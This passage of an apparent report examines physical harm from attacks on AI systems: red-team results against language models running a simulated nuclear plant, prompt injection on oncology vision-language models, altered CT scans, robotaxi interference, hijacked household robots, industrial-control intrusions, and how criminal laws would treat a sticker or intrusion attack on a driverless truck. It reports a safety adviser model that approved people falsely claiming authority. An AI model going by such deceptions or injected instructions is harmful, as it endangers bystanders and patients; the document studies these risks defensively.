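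The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against each of four smaller models. Between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. In a separate experiment, they generated new attacks for each model, and 23.7 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. The replay results may therefore understate how often an attacker could succeed by adapting to one model.

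Fifty of the recorded attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. This is some evidence that using different models can reduce the danger of a shared flaw. In theory, a panel that acted only when all four models agreed would have stopped every recorded attack, though it might also block necessary actions and would take longer to decide.

A safety adviser that runs on the same model as the operators can make attacks more likely to succeed. In one set-up with all the optional safeguards switched on, the researchers added such an adviser. With GPT-5.4-mini, this cut the attackers' success rate from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the rate from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent, and according to the records, the adviser approved many requests from people who falsely claimed authority.

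The plant was a simplified text simulation, and a fixed program replaced the human who approves important actions. Each run stopped as soon as the plant lost a safety function. The results therefore show how the models handle pressure and deception, but they can't be used to estimate the risk of a nuclear accident.

### Altered scans and medical advice

An attack that alters medical scans can harm hospital patients by causing a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor who trusts the image may not notice. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) used AI to add lung tumours to real CT scans and remove them from others. The altered scans misled three radiologists and a cancer-screening model in most cases. The attacker needs access to the hospital's network, and the team intercepted scans in a working hospital during an authorised test. The experiment measured diagnoses but not the treatment patients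 would have received.

Newer medical models that accept both images and text are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, hid instructions in the material they gave to four commercial models. All four were vulnerable, and the instructions could make them overlook visible tumours. An attacker has to get altered material to the model but needs no access to its parameters. No doctor checked the models' answers in these tests, so the researchers did not measure how many errors would reach a patient.

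Attacks on surgical robots can injure a patient more directly. *Mutual Influences of Cybersecurity and Law* (Ludvigsen, 2024) classifies these attacks partly by whether they affect the robot's integrity, availability or the confidentiality of its data. An attack on availability could be dangerous even if the attacker never controlled the robot's movements, because the robot might stop in the middle of an operation.

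## What incident records and official risk assessments show

Researchers carried out the attacks in the experiments and simulations. Incident records can show whether other people attack AI systems in real use and whether anyone gets hurt. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case, outside war, of an attacker making an AI system injure someone or damage property or infrastructure, but the records have too many gaps to prove that this has never happened.

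Attacks on AI systems have caused losses other than physical harm. According to US prosecutors, a man wearing wigs got money by fooling an identity check, and people have repeatedly made robotaxis stop in the street. The closest evidence on physical harm comes from interference with robotaxis and household robots, attacks on industrial plants that did not involve AI, and accidental faults that stopped many machines at once.

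### Blocked robotaxis and hijacked vacuum cleaners

Anyone can stop a robotaxi by blocking its way. Police in Denver suspect one man of about 30 attacks since September 2026 on driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The man reportedly blocked the cars with his own car and traffic cones and threw eggs at them (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Waymo says it had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them. Prosecutors saw no damage and doubted he had committed a crime, but the investigation continues.

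Blocking the car is the simplest kind of AI attack, because it lets the man decide when the car stops, whereas throwing eggs is ordinary vandalism. Activists in San Francisco used a similar method in 2023, when they found that they could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, which took no knowledge of machine learning. The cars stood still, which is usually the safest response to something the software can't interpret, so the main harm to other people was a blocked lane.

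Standing still can be dangerous for a passenger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes how two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco late one night in May 2026. The passenger said that he was trapped inside for about ten minutes while they shattered the windscreen, and that he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. He feared for his life. A human driver would probably have tried to drive away. The case also counts against defences that stop a vehicle whenever its sensors detect an attack, because the attacker may want it to stop.

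Many attacks on robotaxis don't involve the software. Stumpf mentions Waymos that people have smashed or set on fire, and *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports an arrest after another alleged attack in July. People also kick and tip over delivery robots. These attacks damage property, but they would work equally well on a parked car, so they are poor evidence about the dangers of AI. They do show that some people will attack driverless machines in public with no prospect of profit.

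Intruders have also taken over household robots that navigate on their own. In May 2024, they seized control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse at residents through the loudspeakers. One chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles, according to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. The company blamed passwords stolen from other services, but security researchers had earlier found flaws in the robots' own security.

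The residents were frightened but apparently unhurt, perhaps largely because a vacuum cleaner is small and slow. Similar control of a Unitree G1, the humanoid robot that researchers hijacked via Bluetooth, would be more dangerous because the robot weighs about 35 kilograms and can walk.

Police in Cologne confiscated a robot that had groped a 16-year-old girl and were investigating whether young men had been controlling it, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). This would be an attack on an AI system only if the men had taken over someone else's robot. If they were operating their own, they used it as a weapon.

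### Hackers in sewage works, power grids and waterworks

Intruders have been causing physical harm through industrial computers since at least 2000, long before operators began to connect modern AI to them.

| Attack | Equipment the intruders reached | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, Australia, 2000 | Sewage pumps | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage in parks, rivers and hotel grounds |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Circuit breakers of three electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
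| Kyiv, 2016 | A high-voltage substation | Part of the city without power for about an hour |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 (Triton) | Safety controllers in a petrochemical plant | Two plant shutdowns, no injuries |
| Georgia, US, 2026 | Industrial controllers | Notices telling residents to boil their water |

The Maroochy attacker had worked for the company that installed the sewage system's controls, and the local council had turned him down for a job. Over several weeks, he used a laptop and radio equipment to send false commands to the pumping stations. The sewage killed wildlife and polluted places that other people used, so most of the damage was third-party harm. He received a two-year prison sentence.

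In Ukraine in 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers remotely and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the power cut. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

Triton was malware that targeted safety controllers, which shut a plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers seem to have triggered shutdowns by mistake, which led to their discovery. If they had disabled the controllers unnoticed, a later fault or a second attack could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. Nobody knows for certain whether they intended to cause such harm.

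A new series of attacks hit American waterworks in the summer of 2026. The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves, which their owners had left exposed to the internet. Electrical Contractor's *Hackers target water infrastructure* quotes a CISA statement that intruders disconnected the devices and changed the passwords to lock out operators. This led to the notices in Georgia and forced staff to run equipment by hand for a time. In Minnesota, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Some treatment plants shut down briefly, but most utilities kept operating manually and the water remained safe. Neither account mentions an AI system.

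These cases show that an intruder who can send commands to pumps or breakers can deprive people outside the company of electricity or clean water. An intruder who took over an AI program with permission to send those commands could do the same. But the cases provide no evidence that anyone can cause such damage by deceiving a model, because none of them involved one. They may even suggest that attackers will not target the AI as long as they can get in more easily through an exposed controller with a weak password.

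Manual operation limited the damage in Ukraine and Minnesota. An operator who introduces AI and then dismisses the people who can run the plant without it would lose this protection, even if the AI were very hard to attack.

### Faults that stop many machines at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its software for Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one by one, which took days.

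The CrowdStrike outage was caused by a programming error, not an attack. It is the best-known example of the damage a shared flaw can do, because the same file reached machines in airports, banks and hospitals almost simultaneously. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at about 5.4 billion dollars. A poisoned model update could spread through a fleet of robots just as quickly, but making the robots move in a harmful way would be harder than crashing their software, because the malicious update would have to run correctly.

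Robotaxis have had similar failures. Reuters (2026) reported that on the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 vehicles from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, according to AP. One passenger's car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an emergency button and eventually got out alone.

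The police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. Because a hundred cars broke down together, they must have shared a fault or depended on something that failed. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos in which other vehicles had apparently hit some of the stationary cars. If the videos are genuine, a fleet failure has already damaged property, even though stopping is supposed to be the safe option.

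A failure elsewhere can also stop a robotaxi fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos blocked streets because they could not get through junctions where the traffic lights were out, Barmann reports. Someone who attacked the electricity supply could therefore stop robotaxis without tampering with their software. On 4 July 2026, crowds and heavy traffic surrounded the cars, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that they had got stuck in traffic lanes and brought traffic to a standstill. Uber, which has its own commercial interests in the matter, also blamed Waymo.

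In these cases the cars became obstacles. A fault in San Antonio was more worrying because it made Waymos drive into deeply flooded streets, according to Barmann. This shows that a shared flaw can lead cars into danger as well as stop them. Like the Uber crash in Tempe, though, it doesn't show that an attacker could cause such a failure at will.

### Why an attack might not appear in the records

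Databases of AI incidents cover far more than attacks, so their total number of entries does not measure attacks on AI. For example, Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, concerns a former police officer who reportedly used a number-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The officer misused the system, but nobody manipulated it or took control of it.

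The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that also lists accidents and potential hazards. Its entry *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) has an AI-written summary and a warning that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Such entries are useful for finding news reports, but an investigator would still need the operator's technical records to tell a fault from an attack.

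*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) grades its entries by the strength of the evidence, but it covers attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI. By 17 November 2026 it contained 289 entries, of which 177 dated from that year. Only 57 had two or more independent publishers, and according to the website, its figures reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Attacks on AI could be even easier to miss, because they may not leave evidence the way a fraudulent email stays in an inbox. For example, if a sticker on a road sign causes a car not to stop, the attacker can remove the sticker before anyone investigates.

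Lists of security flaws include some that may never have hurt anyone. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new database in which most of the listed robot weaknesses let someone attack the machine without touching it. The database helps manufacturers decide what to repair, but it can't show how often people exploit the flaws.

The owner of the system often controls the evidence. The passenger in San Francisco asked Waymo for the car's video of the attack, and the company refused because it saw no proper legal justification. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. A company that fears bad publicity has little reason to press charges. Reporting duties can help, but only with attacks that the company recognises.

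Investigators can mistake an attack for a fault, or the reverse. In Maroochy, engineers at first looked for technical causes when the pumps malfunctioned. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had tried to raise the amount of lye in the town's drinking water to a dangerous level. Many articles still describe the case as a hack, although the FBI later said that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and a former city manager blamed an employee's error.

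Investigators may know that an attack happened without knowing who carried it out. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), the water attacks of 2026 coincided with US missile strikes on Iran, and CISA had updated a warning about hackers linked to Iran only days before some of the attacks. But investigators had not publicly linked the latest attacks to Iran when ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* was published.

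The machines have not been in service for long either. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf. Suppose that in all this time no attacker had made one of them injure anybody. A common statistical rule gives the highest rate compatible with such a record, at 95 per cent confidence, as 3 divided by the distance:

3 / 270,000,000 miles = 1 injury per 90 million miles

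At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives 208 million miles a year, so a record with no such injuries would still be compatible with a rate of about 2.3 a year. The rule also assumes constant risk and complete records, and neither is a safe assumption here. Attackers may copy each other after one attack succeeds, or may become interested only when there are many more robotaxis. There is much less experience with humanoid robots in homes and language models in control rooms.

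### Official assessments without probabilities

Governments have tried to assess the danger before there is a record of accidents. In October 2023, President Biden gave the US agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to evaluate the risks of AI, including attacks on AI systems. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, which covered one subsector and 16 sectors, including energy, water and transport. In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked whether the agencies had completed six basic tasks in each assessment.

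| Task | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---:|
| Explain the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood | 0 |
| Measure the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify protective measures | 16 |
| Match the measures to the risks | 0 |

None of the 17 assessments measured both how much harm an event could cause and how probable it was. Most described threats, weaknesses and possible effects, but only one estimated a likelihood. The agencies still recommended protective measures, such as backup systems and emergency switches for AI that an attacker has compromised. These may well be sensible, but without a level of risk nobody can tell which to put in place first. The freight company would have the same problem if it knew that an attack would cause 2,000,000 euros of damage but not that the chance of one was 1 per cent.

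GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was partly to blame, because it had not asked for likelihoods in its template. The agencies also complained about the short deadline, and CISA, part of DHS, pointed to the lack of historical data. David Hinchman, a GAO director, similarly told MeriTalk that agencies were "just starting to keep those records" (*DHS Needs to Hone AI Risk Assessment for Critical Infrastructure*).

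Agencies can rank risks roughly even when a lack of past incidents makes a precise probability impossible. An agency could ask how many AI systems in its sector can send commands to equipment, how many an outsider can reach, and how well attacks worked in tests. A revised template from August 2024 allowed percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood. GAO did not disclose which sectors had which gaps because the information could be sensitive, so outsiders cannot use its review to compare sectors such as water and transport.

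One possible explanation for the lack of confirmed accidents is that AI had little control over equipment in 2024. According to DHS findings summarised by GAO, most sectors had introduced AI mainly to support functions that were already partly automated and expected to use it for more complex ones later. Attackers would then have had few chances to cause physical damage through AI, and the lack of accidents so far would be a poor guide to a period in which it controls more.

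DHS agreed to improve its guidance and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in March he ordered a review of infrastructure policy. DHS says it can't develop new sector assessments until that review is complete. In July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a new target date of 31 March 2027, when the original assessments will be more than three years old.

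## Criminal law: deceiving a machine and endangering the public

Prosecutors in Denver doubted that the man suspected of blocking Waymo's taxis had committed a crime, although he could make the taxis stop whenever he liked. Two kinds of criminal law could apply to people who attack AI systems: computer-crime statutes, which protect computers against intrusion and sabotage, and endangerment offences, which protect people. An endangerment offence, such as dangerous driving, is complete once someone has created a danger, even if nobody gets hurt.

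The driverless truck is a good test case for both. The attacker puts a sticker on the stop sign, or breaks into the truck's computer over a network and makes it ignore the sign. The truck may then hit the pedestrian or stop in time. A prosecutor needs a law that covers the attacker's method, and the sentence should reflect the danger to bystanders.

### Is a sticker a form of hacking?

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. One provision forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Another forbids knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. The act defines damage as leaving data, software or a system no longer intact or fully available. Courts have counted a mobile phone as a computer,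 so a driverless truck should count too.

Someone who alters a sign never enters the truck's computer, so the access provision doesn't apply. The damage provision is harder to rule out. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which an engineer at a driverless car company finds a way to deface a stop sign so that cars speed up. The company's founder takes his own fleet off the road and defaces the signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign and collides with another vehicle, injuring someone.

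The founder arguably transmitted information from the sign to the car, and this endangered the public. If he had caused the same crash by altering the car's firmware, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. Courts have also read "transmission" broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, the defendant used a radio signal to jam the system that dispatched police and handled emergency calls, and the court accepted the signal as a transmission.

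Calo and colleagues consider the opposite case about equally strong. The founder did not bypass any security measure, and it seems a stretch to treat a small change to a camera's view as the transmission of code. They compare him with the defendant in *United States v. Kane*, who discovered that an electronic poker machine declared him the winner if he pressed its buttons in a certain order. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the CFAA because he had not circumvented anything.

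The comparison with the gambler is imperfect because he was allowed to press the buttons, whereas the founder had no right to alter a road sign. But the CFAA concerns permission to do something to the computer, and the sign belongs to the road authority, not to the owner of the car.

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, are more willing to apply the act. They argue that putting stickers on a stop sign is a way of transmitting code that damages the car. In a similar example, an altered cheque misleads a bank's image recognition system, and they count the bank's lost money as the damage. That is hard to reconcile with the statutory definition of damage, which concerns data and systems.

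Two years later, two members of that team reached a different result for an online image service with paying users in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020). The paper examined eight kinds of attack. The table shows five of them, using the narrow reading of the access provision that the Supreme Court has since largely adopted.

| Attack | Violates the access provision | Violates the damage provision |
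|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No |
| Making a model do a task it was not built for | No | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Yes |
| Tampering with a model while someone downloads it | Yes | Possibly |
| Exploiting a flaw in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes |

They conclude that evasion attacks do not cause damage, because a deceived model gives a wrong answer but remains intact and available. This reasoning follows the definition of damage more closely than the earlier paper's does. A truck may still differ from an online service, because it can store a mistaken detection, as three of the four cars in Wang's memory test did. A prosecutor could argue that a false speed limit in a truck's memory impairs the integrity of its data, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

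Prompt injection fits the act's wording better than a sticker does. A sign with landing instructions for a drone is a command in the ordinary sense, and the calendar invitations that opened an apartment's windows were sent over the internet. The table has no row for prompt injection, but the closest is probably the row on making a model do a task it was not built for, which counts as damage.

The outcome under the CFAA therefore depends heavily on the attacker's technique. If a truck runs over a pedestrian because someone poisoned its model, the attacker has probably violated the act, but he may not have if he fooled the truck with a sticker instead.

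### Traffic and homicide laws still apply

Musser and colleagues advised against new laws on "AI hacking" because existing laws probably cover malicious attacks. Their argument is convincing for the sticker on the stop sign, since defacing a road sign is illegal in most places whether a person or a machine is driving. Prosecutors can also consider manslaughter or murder if the pedestrian dies, and assault or a similar charge if she survives.

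Prosecutors have used homicide law in this way when the drivers were human. In 1997, a Florida jury found three road-sign thieves guilty of manslaughter after three teenagers died at a junction where the stop sign was down. An appeals court later overturned the convictions. Such a charge does not depend on a computer, so it would work equally well if the missing sign had misled a truck's software.

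These laws don't always require a victim either. Under section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which applies in England and Wales, a person who intentionally interferes with a vehicle or traffic equipment can go to prison for up to seven years if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A few strips of tape may not look dangerous to someone who knows nothing about vision models, but the court must also consider what the defendant knew. An attacker who had tested the tape on a vision model could hardly use its harmless appearance as a defence.

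Road traffic offences don't cover attacks on a kitchen robot or a hospital scanner. Ordinary offences against the person still apply, but most require an injury or an intention to cause one. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, contains a more general offence of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. It would cover an attacker who made a robot swing a knife close to somebody's hand. But the code classes the offence as a misdemeanour, a minor offence, which seems too lenient for someone who endangers hundreds of people by exploiting a flaw that many machines share.

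### The risk to researchers

Extending the CFAA to cover the sticker could have unwelcome effects. Calo and colleagues ask how a court that convicts the founder could then acquit someone who wears make-up to mislead a face recognition camera. Physical harm doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, because a deceived car doesn't always crash and some attacks on government computers violate the act without causing any harm. A traveller who wore such make-up at an airport might therefore be guilty of hacking.

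Security researchers deceive machines on purpose, and the CFAA has no exception for them, although copyright law exempts good-faith research on encryption. In 2020, as Siva Kumar and colleagues explained, a researcher's legal position also depended on where they were. Four federal appeals courts had held that people could exceed their authorised access merely by using a computer for an improper purpose, such as one that broke a company's terms of service. Three other courts had disagreed. Someone who copied a model by sending it many queries might therefore have broken the law in Texas but not in California.

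The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and the Court did so in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police officer who had searched a database in exchange for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use that database. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who test security in good faith and try to avoid harming anyone.

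Researchers are therefore safer, but they still face some legal risk. A later administration can change the policy, the policy doesn't bind companies that sue under the act, and *Van Buren* concerned only the access provision. Companies can reduce the remaining risk by running programmes that invite outsiders to look for flaws. Musser and colleagues point out that these programmes give researchers the authorisation they need.

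Endangerment offences threaten this work much less. Wang's team tested borrowed and rented cars on the roof of a car park, and Sato's team aimed its laser at a lidar on a private road. If researchers keep bystanders away, they don't endanger the public, whatever they do to the machine. A ban on deceiving AI systems, by contrast, would cover both the careful experiment and the sticker outside a school.

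### How four laws treat the danger

Under the CFAA, danger increases the maximum sentence for someone who has already committed a computer offence. Intentional damage with no aggravating result carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the attack injures someone, threatens public health or safety, or damages ten or more computers within a year. It is 20 years if the attacker tries to cause serious injury or knowingly or recklessly causes it, and life if the attacker tries to kill someone or knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Someone who hacks into a truck could therefore face ten years or more even if it stops just in time. In the sticker case, prosecutors would first have to win the argument about transmission and damage.

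Section 3ZA of the UK Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2015, makes it an offence to knowingly do an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" that causes serious damage or creates a significant risk of it. The attacker must intend that damage or be reckless about it. Serious damage can include death, injury or the disruption of water, energy, transport or health services. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or creates a significant risk of death or serious illness or injury.

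The section doesn't require access, so a prosecutor could argue that a sticker aimed at a truck's camera is an act in relation to the truck's computer. In 2006 the English High Court decided that a company's implied consent to receive emails did not cover a flood of them meant to disrupt its system. By analogy, the freight company consents to its truck reading road signs but not to somebody showing it false ones. But an email enters a computer in a way that a sticker doesn't, and a court might refuse to extend the reasoning to stickers.

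A court would also have to decide what counts as a significant risk. In the truck example, with its invented figures, a single passage past the altered sign has a 4.5 per cent chance of hurting someone, and it is debatable whether that is significant. Over twenty passages the chance is about 60 per cent, which surely is significant. The charge should therefore describe the sticker's effect on all the traffic it was likely to meet.

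EU Directive 2013/40 sets minimum rules on attacks against information systems, which member states put into their own criminal codes. It covers illegal access and serious interference with systems or data. Member states must generally set a maximum sentence of at least two years. For interference that causes serious damage or targets a critical infrastructure system, the maximum must be at least five years. An intruder who tampers with a waterworks' control system therefore faces the higher maximum even if staff intervene before anyone loses water.

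The directive does not fit the sticker attack well, because the attacker neither enters the system nor alters data stored in it. It also links the danger to the computer under attack, although the damage may occur elsewhere. In the simulated attack on the Swiss demand forecast, the attacker could falsify data from an outside weather company. That company's computers might not count as critical infrastructure, even though grid customers could lose their electricity. If the grid operator found enough reserve power in time, the higher maximum penalty might not apply.

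Section 315b of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who endangers a person's life or health, or someone else's valuable property, by damaging traffic equipment or vehicles, creating obstacles, or interfering with road traffic in a similar and equally dangerous way. The section doesn't mention computers, but a sticker on a stop sign and a false command to the brakes can both qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the attacker wanted to cause an accident or caused a serious injury. Someone who carelessly endangers others can also go to prison, but for a shorter time.

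German courts usually require a near miss, in which only luck prevented the damage. If the truck brakes smoothly because its map shows a junction, there is no near miss. The attacker may then be guilty of an attempt, but only if he intended the danger or at least accepted it.

The table applies the four laws to the truck. It reflects their wording, since there seem to be no court decisions on such attacks.

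| Law | Sticker, pedestrian seriously injured | Intrusion, pedestrian seriously injured | Truck stops in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CFAA | Disputed | Up to 20 years | Intrusion: up to 10 years for a threat to public safety, more for attempted serious injury |
| UK section 3ZA | Arguable, up to life | Up to life | Same maximum if the risk was significant |
| EU directive | Probably not covered | Maximum of at least 5 years if the damage is serious | Intrusion: usually a maximum of at least 2 years |
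| German section 315b | Up to 10 years | Up to 10 years | Full offence after a near miss, otherwise perhaps an attempt |

Charging an attempt can be complicated. Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who defaces a stop sign attempts to attack every car that passes, even cars driven by humans. An endangerment offence avoids this problem if prosecutors can show that the sign put at least one person in danger.

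Section 315b deals with the sticker most directly, but it applies only to roads. Other German offences protect railways, aircraft and public utilities, but none of them covers a robot in a private kitchen. Section 3ZA could apply to both a kitchen robot and a truck if the courts accept the attacker's method as an act in relation to a computer.

### A model law for AI crime

*Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025) is a non-binding template for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded justice and security programme, published it in August 2025. Most of it concerns criminals who use AI for purposes such as fraud or deepfakes, but Article 8 covers attacks on AI systems.

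Article 8 applies to "any voluntary intervention intended to alter the foreseeable functioning" of an AI system. This wording covers stickers, backdoors and signs with false orders as well as intrusions, so it avoids the American dispute about transmission. The difficulties are in the conditions that follow.

One paragraph of the model law applies only if the attacker's sole purpose is to commit an offence that the law regulates. Someone who crashes a rival's truck to steal its cargo and ruin the rival's reputation has two purposes, and so may fall outside the paragraph. It is also unclear whether running over a pedestrian is an offence under the model law. Article 5 lists the use of AI to cause a death as an aggravating circumstance, which normally increases the sentence for some other crime, but later articles refer to the offences established in Articles 5 to 11.

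Another paragraph has no such requirement. It applies when an intervention is likely to influence an AI system's decision that affects third parties. Peralta and colleagues may have had loans or welfare benefits in mind, but a truck that decides whether to stop for pedestrians fits the wording. The crime would be complete even if the truck stopped in time. However, the paragraph doesn't require any danger, so it could also apply to a job applicant who hides flattering text in a CV to influence a screening program, whose decision affects the other applicants.

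Articles 5 and 7 concern AI as a tool, so a court would have to decide whether an attacker "uses" an AI system that he has hijacked. In ordinary language he does, just as a thief who runs someone over with a stolen car has used the car. The model law defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but Articles 5 and 7 don't require such authority, so the attacker probably doesn't need to own the system or have permission to use it.

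Article 5 complicates this with its own definition. The use must help the offender to evade the police, amplify an attack, reach more victims or achieve something similar, "all while minimizing the risk of detection". An intruder who steers a whole fleet from another country easily meets this definition. It is doubtful that someone who puts a sticker on one sign does, partly because deceiving a machine is not obviously the same as using it. An intruder who sends commands straight to the brakes bypasses the model, so he may not be using the AI at all. This most direct form of hijacking could therefore escape the heavier sentence, although an intruder who killed someone on purpose would still be guilty of murder.

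The same question matters more under Article 7, which makes it an offence to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Article 5's definition doesn't apply there. An attacker who tricked a waterworks' AI into stopping the pumps would probably have used it against the waterworks. A legislature could remove the doubt by adding that "use" includes making somebody else's system act.

Under the model law, a person whose attempt fails for reasons beyond their control is liable as a main perpetrator, so the attacker would be liable even though the truck stopped. The model law leaves the length of sentences to each country. Article 11 protects authorised security testing only from that article's own offences, which concern tools and passwords. Article 8 has no similar exception, so a researcher who tested a printed sign on a robotaxi without the company's permission could be committing a crime.

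Article 21 would give investigators access to data from a compromised AI system. This could be useful when the operator has little reason to cooperate, as when Waymo refused to give a passenger the video of an attack on his car.

### For and against a separate offence

International work on the subject is at an early stage. In 2024, according to *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, there was not yet a major EU initiative to adapt criminal liability to AI. Later that year, *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2024) was written to prepare for talks in the Council of Europe's committee on crime problems. A draft Council of Europe questionnaire from June 2025 aims at shared principles for national laws, and its first topic is AI as a tool of crime.

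The International Association of Penal Law (AIDP) looked more closely at AI as a target in a 2023 Bucharest colloquium on AI systems as "Instruments and Victims", according to its *International Colloquia*. To prepare for the colloquium, Miró used *Questionnaire* to ask national experts about attacks that harm an AI system's owner and also endanger other interests. One question was whether existing offences are enough, or whether unauthorised attacks on AI need a separate offence because their results can vary so much.

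The association prefers small changes and new interpretations of existing law, according to *Umjetna inteligencija i kazneno pravo* (Đurđević, 2024), a Croatian summary of its resolutions. It sees no reason to give robots and AI systems special protection for their economic value and would treat them like other computers. It accepts new offences where AI greatly increases the danger or makes possible a kind of attack that no existing offence covers. Courts can't simply fill such a gap themselves, because people must be able to tell from the law what is forbidden.

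The association also holds that the mere involvement of AI should not increase a sentence. This partly conflicts with Article 5 of the model law, though that article requires the AI to have given the offender some advantage. The association's position seems sounder for hijacked machines, because a pedestrian hit by a truck is no worse off if a model was steering it than if an ordinary computer program was.

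Italy has chosen a separate offence for tampering with AI systems in a way that creates a real danger to life, safety or national security. Justice Minister Carlo Nordio announced the penalties on 10 June 2026, arguing that they would fill gaps that new technology had opened, according to LaPresse's *AI Nordio new offence concerning risks to public safety and national security* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports a penalty of three to ten years for tampering with high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses of AI that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

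The best argument for such an offence is that it can apply to every method of attack and every kind of machine. It can also cover an attack that could have hurt many people but happened to hurt none. Suppose someone poisons an update for 1,000 household robots and an engineer discovers it an hour before the robots would have started to misbehave. This would be a minor matter under an offence that depends on the resulting harm. Miró raises the same concern when he asks whether criminal codes that grade guilt by the damage done are suited to a technology that can multiply that damage.

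But a new offence can easily be too severe. A three-year minimum sentence might be right for the person who poisoned the update. It would be absurd for an activist who puts a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet, unless the stationary car put somebody in real danger. The requirement of danger in Nordio's announcement is therefore essential.

The attacker's state of mind should matter too. One person alters a sign to kill, another to embarrass a competitor, and a third as a joke, perhaps believing that the truck has other sensors and will stop anyway. The CFAA requires intentional damage to a computer, which the third person may not have intended, while section 3ZA also covers recklessness and section 315b covers even carelessness. Recklessness seems a reasonable minimum for a new offence with heavy penalties, because few people can judge how a vision model will react to a sticker.

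Overlapping laws are another problem. An intruder who makes a truck hit a pedestrian has already committed a computer crime and a violent crime, and a special AI offence would add a third charge. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2018 that American prosecutors often seek higher charges and would probably add wire fraud for the altered cheque. Long lists of charges can pressure a defendant to plead guilty. The Italian tampering offence limits the overlap by applying only if the act is not a more serious crime.

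The German and English traffic offences suggest a simpler solution. Neither mentions AI, yet both can cover an attack on a driverless truck. A legislature could create a similar offence for people who interfere with robots, medical equipment or other machines and knowingly or recklessly put others in serious danger. The law would not have to define AI, and prosecutors would not have to establish whether the attacker deceived the model or bypassed it.

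### Companies as offenders

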